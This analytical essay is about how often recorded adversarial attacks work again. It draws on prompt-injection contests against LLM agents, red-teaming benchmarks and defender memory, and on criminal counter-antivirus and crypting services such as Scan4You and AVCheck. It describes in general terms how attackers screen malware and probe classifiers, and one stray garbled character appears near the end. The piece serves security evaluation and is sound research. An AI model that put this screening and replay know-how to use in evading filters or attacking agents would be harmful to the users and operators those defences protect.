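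Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats this as a possible solution to the problem. The result is a large improvement, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the result would be compatible with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar ones. At that rate, they would need to try about 43 scenarios on average to succeed once.

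These published rates measure how often a search finds a successful attack, but not how often that attack would work again, which is the replay error rate. An attacker who needs more than one success has to know both. Two models could both have a 2% success rate within 15 attempts, but a successful prompt, when replayed, might work almost every time on one and one time in fifty on the other.

### How often a recorded attack works again

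Jain and colleagues tested whether successful attacks would work again. They took every input, up to and including the one that worked, from each of 62 successful battles. They replayed each sequence three times against each of the three models, starting a fresh session for every input. On the model it had originally worked on, a sequence succeeded again in 125 of 186 trials (67%).

That rate is far below the 100% for a fixed model with no random element, but it probably understates what an attacker could achieve. Some of the recorded successes must have been flukes, and an attacker could repeat each one a few times and keep only the most reliable. However, a trial counted as a success if any input in the sequence worked, so the rate for a single input may be lower.

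On the other two models, the recorded sequences worked in 44 of 372 trials, or 12%. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. These results suggest that an attacker who has to test attacks on a substitute model first would do better with one that is hard to beat, although the 26 successes came from only 12 different attacks.

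*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the same pattern in a much larger contest. Over a month, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 language models to break their own rules in 44 scenarios. Participants wrote their attacks for prize money. Automated judges decided which attacks had worked, and human experts handled appeals.

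The success rate for the same month of attacks depends on whether it is measured per attempt, per user session or per goal. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The average rate per session, which could include several attempts, was 12.7%. The rate per goal was 100%, because every model broke its rules at least once for every kind of behaviour that the contest targeted. This last measure is the closest to the rule in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

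Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them again on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios when tested with one recorded attack per scenario, and most models did so in nearly all the scenarios when tested with ten. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, so nobody had written these attacks for them.

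These rates mix replay on the same model with transfer from other models, and the selection favoured strong attacks, so they don't estimate how often an average successful attack works again. In a separate test of transfer, Zou and colleagues found that attacks worked best on the models they had originally succeeded against, and that attacks that had succeeded against more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too.

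In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before calculating these rates, they removed repeats, so the same attack on the same model and scenario counted only once.

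That is a sensible way to measure how productive the search was, and it prevents one enthusiastic participant from distorting the results. But it means the 0.5% rate doesn't predict how Opus 4.5 would respond to someone who already has a working attack. The attack success rate against the model was much higher, at 63%, on the Gray Swan benchmark, with a different set of attacks and 100 attempts.

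Successes against each model also rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants were still finding new mistakes at the end about as fast as at the beginning. For a fixed model, this suggests that the contest found only some of the mistakes these participants could have found.

### Does it help if the model remembers?

Jain and colleagues also tested defenders that kept a memory of earlier attempts in the same battle, and so changed from one attempt to the next. The attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 battles against defenders without memory, but in only 17 of 54 against defenders with it. Presumably, a defender with memory can recognise a string of similar requests as a likely attack, much as a query-memory defence detects a series of similar pictures.

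The result is less clear than it looks, because the attacker was wrongly told that the defender had no memory. When Jain and colleagues gave the attacker instructions suited to a defender with memory, it succeeded in only 8 of 54 battles. They note that both the defender's memory and the attacker's instructions differed from the original test, in which the attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 battles. With the new instructions, the attacker succeeded in just 2 of 54 battles against defenders without memory, so the instructions had made it much worse. Under these instructions, defenders with memory failed more often than those without, although the difference between 8 and 2 could be due to chance.

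The memory lasts only as long as the session, so it has the same weakness against replay as a separate query history for each account.

### Old attacks and new searches

The recorded attacks from these contests make convenient benchmarks because an evaluator can run the same few thousand texts on every new model and compare the scores. Such a benchmark tests replay. A failure is serious because it means a known attack still works and anyone with a copy can use it.

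A pass is much harder to interpret than a failure, because a low score may mean only that someone has patched the texts in the benchmark. A developer could store all of those texts and make the model refuse exact copies. The score would fall to zero, but an attacker who writes new texts would succeed as often as before. Training the model to refuse the recorded texts may also stop variations on them, but the score doesn't show how far that protection extends.

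Blocking only exact copies of known attacks would work particularly poorly for language models. Zou and colleagues found one attack that, with only the part naming the goal changed, worked in 58% of all scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Each version is a different text, so this defense would catch none of the new ones.

A patch that stops new attacks on some tasks can still fail on others. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions about which parts of the input to trust, then let an attacker search again. In two of the six tasks, the attacker's successes fell from 23 in 90 battles to none, so a benchmark containing only those two tasks would have given the new instructions a perfect score. In a third task, where the defender had to keep another user's password secret, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 battles both before and after the change.

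Recorded attacks can also miss a model's weakness if nobody found it on the models they were recorded on. Live attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal the password in 9 of 15 battles, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each failed that task only once. But when Jain and colleagues replayed attacks recorded on those two models against Opus, only 4 of 150 trials succeeded, which on its own would make Opus look very secure.

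A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful over time. According to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced the older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. The models may have become generally more robust, or developers may have benefited from having more than a year to deal with that kind of attack. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and there is no evidence that Anthropic trained its models on the benchmark. Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% on the replacement, which shows that it still had weaknesses.

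Evaluators have tried several ways to keep testing models against new attacks. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard, with new attacks from later contests, so that developers couldn't tune their models to the test. Dziemian and colleagues intend to hold new contests about every three months. Jain and colleagues prevent such tuning by generating every attack during the test, but their scores then depend on how good the attacking model is, so an unchanged defender will score worse as attackers improve.

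An evaluator could test whether a model had received a narrow patch by randomly dividing a set of recorded attacks in half, giving the developer one half and keeping the other secret. Suppose the attacks in both halves originally succeed 67% of the time, and the disclosed ones never succeed after the developer's changes. If the secret attacks still succeed 60% of the time, the developer has mostly patched individual items. If their success rate also falls to near zero, the improvement extends at least to attacks of the same kind, although a new search might still find a different kind.

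The way Dziemian and colleagues shared their attacks comes close to this. They gave each developer the successful attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the complete collection to the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. Those institutes could test a new model with attacks that its developer has never received. However, the attacks would not be split at random, and those on other companies' models would probably work less often even if the developer had patched nothing.

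## Screening and repetition against deployed systems

A failed attack has little consequence in a contest or a published test, but against a system in use, the attacker may have to pay for each try or risk arrest. A test-set attack on a working system is practical only if the attacker can probe it cheaply and safely, see the results, choose to some extent what to submit, and gain more from repeating one of the system's mistakes than from causing it once.

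Several attacks that researchers often use as motivation fail the last condition because the mistake is easy to detect. Gilmer and colleagues consider a driver who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. This only ensures that a person looks at the photograph. Likewise, if a cash machine reads a cheque as worth more than the amount written on it, the bank can check the stored image and reverse the payment.

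An attacker may also have an easier option than subtly altering a stop sign to make a self-driving car misread it, which takes skill and may not work. The attacker could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and leaves no sign for the classifier to read.

### A guarded door and a detector of fakes

At Goodfellow's guarded door, an intruder whose patterned glasses fail to fool the face recognition system may be arrested. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, that each failure leads to arrest with probability a, and that the intruder keeps trying until one or the other happens. The chance of getting in is then

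s / (s + (1 − s)a)

| Chance of arrest after each failure | Chance of getting in if s = 1% | Chance of getting in if s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

When a failed attempt is likely to lead to arrest, making the system ten times harder to fool cuts the intruder's chances about tenfold. Goodfellow therefore thinks a low error rate on altered faces is a valuable deterrent if intruders have to experiment at the door. If failed attempts have no consequences, the same improvement only makes it take longer to find an altered face that works.

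Intruders with a private copy of the face recognition system can search for glasses that fool it before they visit the door. If they can't buy the product, Goodfellow suggests that they could build several face recognition models of their own and look for glasses that fool all of them. The glasses may still fail at the door, because the real system may not make the same mistake. But if it makes half of the mistakes they find, one visit has a 50% chance of success, compared with 1% for an intruder who guesses.

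An attacker with a perfect copy of the software still can't use it to test how the guard will react. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the guard might compare the visitor with the picture the system has matched, in which case a good prosthetic disguise would be more useful than patterned glasses. They find a different version more convincing, in which cameras look for people who are banned from an area and a group of banned people wants to get any one of its members inside. The guards don't know the faces on the list. The group can try any disguise on any member, and the system only has to fail to recognise one of them, not match them with a particular person.

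Goodfellow's other example, a detector of faked images, meets all four conditions. Suppose the detector misses 1% of fakes. An attacker who uploads fakes from anonymous accounts needs about 100 on average to find one that gets through, and can then spread that image widely. Goodfellow adds that the detector's approval would make the image more credible than if no detector existed, so a detector that catches 99% of fakes could leave the public worse off than having none.

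He also expects the search to get shorter. In theory, with enough data and computing power, the makers of fakes could produce images from the same distribution as real ones. No detector that looks only at the image could do better than chance, so the attacker would need about two uploads. He suggests that cryptographic signatures on genuine images may be more useful than detectors in the long run. In the meantime, a website could make screening harder by delaying its verdicts, since the attacker has to see which images it flags, but fakes would circulate unflagged during the delay.

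### Scan4You

Antivirus software is the clearest real case of private screening, because anyone can install a copy and test files on it. A *counter antivirus service* does this for paying customers. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* describes one of the largest, which operated from 2009 until May 2017 and checked files against more than 35 antivirus programs. A single scan cost 15 cents, and $30 a month bought 100,000 scans. If the programs detected a customer's malware, the customer could change it and scan it again until they no longer detected it.

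Customers could also automate the process. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, the developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit, built the scanning service into it. Criminals used Citadel to infect over 11 million computers, causing more than $500 million in fraud losses. Another customer tested malware that was then used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States, a theft that cost one retailer about $292 million.

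A jury convicted Ruslans Bondars, who had created the service with a childhood friend, and in 2018 a judge sentenced him to 168 months in prison. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion. The service earned far less. Trend Micro estimates its income at about $15,000 a month in 2013 and thinks this may later have doubled or tripled. Even at $45,000 a month, it would have taken in about $4 million over its lifetime.

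Scan4You's customers tested successive versions of a malicious program against antivirus programs, then sent out one that passed. As in a test-set attack by someone with a private copy of the model, defenders saw none of the failures, and the live attack could begin with a file already known to be misclassified. But the customers altered their files after each failure, so this was ordinary evasion, with the search done in private. It also didn't depend on machine learning, which many antivirus programs don't use.

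Customers presumably used the results of each scan to guide their alterations, because random changes would rarely have got past so many programs. If each of 35 programs independently missed half of all new versions, only about one version in 34 billion would get past them all. Customers must have learned from the results what to change, benefited from mistakes that the programs shared, or settled for getting past the programs their victims used.

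The evidence on repetition is weaker. People use the Citadel toolkit to produce many different versions, so its 11 million infections are not all replays of one mistake. Neither the Justice Department nor Trend Micro reports how many victims received an identical file, or how long a file that had passed the scan continued to escape detection.

### A search that the defender could see

Security researchers and system administrators also scan suspicious files with many antivirus programs, using legitimate services such as VirusTotal. These services share what they receive with security companies, so an attacker who used one for screening would give those companies the malware before releasing it. Scan4You promised not to share anything. In *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020), the appeal ruling that upheld the conviction, Judge Diaz called anonymity the service's "key feature". Bondars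 maintained that he had built it for legitimate purposes, but the judges pointed out that he had advertised it on hacking forums.

The operators only partly kept their promise. They had to run dozens of antivirus programs on separate virtual machines and stop each one from reporting to its maker, which they mostly managed for files. But Scan4You also let customers check whether antivirus companies had blocked a web address, and for Trend Micro's product, each of these checks went to Trend Micro's servers.

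In the summer of 2012, Trend Micro researchers were following a group that used a kit called g01pack to infect visitors to websites. They noticed that someone in Latvia kept checking whether Trend Micro had blocked the addresses that hosted the attack, minutes before the group began using them. The same computers checked many other malicious addresses, including some Trend Micro had never seen. They also regularly checked a dummy address belonging to Scan4You, apparently to confirm that the service's scripts still worked, which made Scan4You's queries easy to identify.

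Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* reports that in many cases the company could then block a new address before the criminals used it. The customer's check had correctly shown that the address wasn't blocked, but it also helped Trend Micro to block it. This is close to the changing defence that Goodfellow called for. It was also quicker than the query memories that researchers have tested in the laboratory, which can flag an input only after receiving the same input or a similar one.

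This worked because few honest people would check a website's reputation through a criminal service, so a query from Scan4You was good evidence that the address was malicious. A photo website has no such evidence when an anonymous user uploads a picture. Trend Micro doesn't report what share of addresses it blocked in time, and as a security company that helped the FBI with the case, it has an interest in presenting its role as useful.

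### AVCheck and the disguise services

On 27 May 2025, police in several countries shut down another counter antivirus service, AVCheck. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes it as one of the largest used by cybercriminals worldwide. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports the seizure of four domains and a server after investigators made undercover purchases from the sites. The operation was part of Endgame, an international campaign against services that support malware.

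The other three domains were Crypt.guru, Cryptor.live and Cryptor.biz, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. They sold *crypting*, which disguises a malicious program so that antivirus software is less likely to recognise it. In *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) describes criminals who disguised their malware, tested it on AVCheck or a similar service, and released it only once it was undetectable.

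Crypting is even further from a test-set attack than Scan4You's basic service, because it deliberately alters the program to disguise it. A criminal with access to crypting also doesn't need to replay a file. When antivirus companies learn to recognise one version, the criminal can disguise the program again and test the result before sending it out. An attacker who stockpiles mistakes to defeat the memorisation defence does something similar, but has to collect natural examples, whereas a crypting customer can produce new candidates on demand.

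The evidence of harm is less settled than in the Scan4You case. In warrant applications, the FBI linked the disguise service Cryptor.biz to the ransomware group Ryuk and to at least 37 other investigations. No defendant has had a chance to contest those claims, and the figure of 37 applies to Cryptor.biz, not to AVCheck.

Closing the service removed one means of screening, and the police also gained information about people who had already used it. TechNadu's *Operation Endgame* reports that the police exploited the administrators' errors to seize the user database, which contained usernames, e-mail addresses and payment details. Customers had paid for scans that were supposed to be untraceable. If investigators can identify them years later, screening on such a service carries some risk of arrest, even for people whose malware passed every test.

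### When the platform remembers the original

In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, and an automated system looks for copied material by comparing the stream with the official broadcast. The system catches exact copies most easily, so the pirate has to vary the stream.

Gilmer and colleagues write that attacks on copyright detection happen in practice and often use large, obvious changes. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and a news report they cite describes people hiding films inside 360-degree videos to get past YouTube's copyright checks. Viewers who want to watch a match put up with a strange border or a poor picture, so a defence that looks only for copies with tiny changes misses much of what pirates do.

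In the weapon-filter example, the uploader can choose any photograph of a gun and send it unaltered once the classifier has let it through. The pirate has to upload the particular match that the audience wants to watch for free, and so screens ways of altering the video instead. Once a type of alteration works, the pirate can presumably replay it on the next match, even though the video is new. A platform that stores the altered copy would stop that copy from appearing again but might not stop the same type of alteration on different footage.

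This is content-preserving evasion, not a test-set attack, but it does show a limit of the memorisation defence. If viewers accept large changes, the platform has to treat very different-looking videos as copies, and looser matching makes it more likely to block a legitimate video. Gilmer and colleagues don't report how the platforms responded or how many streams they missed.

### Mistakes found for fun

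Users who posted mistakes made by the "Not Hotdog" app come closest to using unaltered inputs. They could point a phone at anything and get an answer at once, without risk. Gilmer and colleagues say these users can be seen as carrying out the test-set attack, at least in the photographs that involved little staging. They concede that the app has little commercial importance, but find it interesting because its users ignored the idea that an attack has to be imperceptible.

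This case lacks one condition for replay, because users don't profit from repeating an error. A granola bar that the app classifies as a hot dog is funny once, but the user has no reason to submit it 10,000 times. The tweets show that untrained people can do the screening, but they contain no replay phase. Gilmer and colleagues don't mention any change to the app in response, and its makers had little reason to make one.

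In the malware cases, by contrast, the attackers had a strong reason to reuse a file that worked, but they had altered it to get it past the defences. None of these cases is a documented example of someone finding a natural mistake in a deployed classifier and then profiting from submitting the same input repeatedly. The app and the antivirus services make it plausible that people would do this, because finding the mistake and resubmitting the input are both easy for people with a reason to try.

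### Attacks that nobody records

Cases become public when someone boasts or gets caught by investigators. A Twitter search for an app's mistakes returns the mistakes people thought worth posting, but not the hundreds of objects they may have tried first. If 100 users posted a mistake, the same tweets would appear whether 200 people had looked for one or 10,000. So nobody can use the tweets to calculate a success rate or tell how long a typical search took.

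The records of the antivirus services have a similar problem, because prosecutors chose customers whose malware had done enormous damage. The two losses that the Justice Department describes in most detail come to about $0.8 billion, less than 4% of the total loss the court found. In its announcement, the department doesn't explain the rest or say how many customers tested a program and gave up, or released it and failed anyway.

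The size of Scan4You is uncertain. The sentencing announcement calls it one of the largest services of its kind, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*, published four months earlier, calls it the largest. Both say only that it had "at least thousands of users". Trend Micro could compare services because it received their checks of web addresses, but it had only samples of those checks and couldn't see services that never contacted its servers.

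The effect of Scan4You's shutdown in May 2017 is hard to judge. Its main known competitor, VirusCheckMate, did not become noticeably busier in the following weeks. In its longer report, Trend Micro infers that most of Scan4You's users had stopped using such services altogether. In its shorter article, it says only that most had apparently stopped using a public one. The二 narrower claim is safer, because the company had already found that some criminal groups ran private services. Some customers may also have gone to AVCheck, one of the sites seized in 2025. Trend Micro's comparison doesn't include those sites, which criminals had used for more than a decade, according to The Record.

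Attacks on a content filter can be even harder to count, because a successful attack looks like normal use. When the weapon filter passes the rifle photograph, the website's log records an accepted upload, as it will for the next 10,000 copies. The website's operators will discover the error only if someone looks at the picture.

A website could look for replay by having people check a random sample of accepted uploads. If copies of one misclassified photograph made up 1% of those uploads, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The sample has to include repeats in proportion to how often they arrive. If the website removed duplicates first to save reviewers time, the photograph would count as one picture among perhaps millions, and the reviewers would almost certainly miss it.
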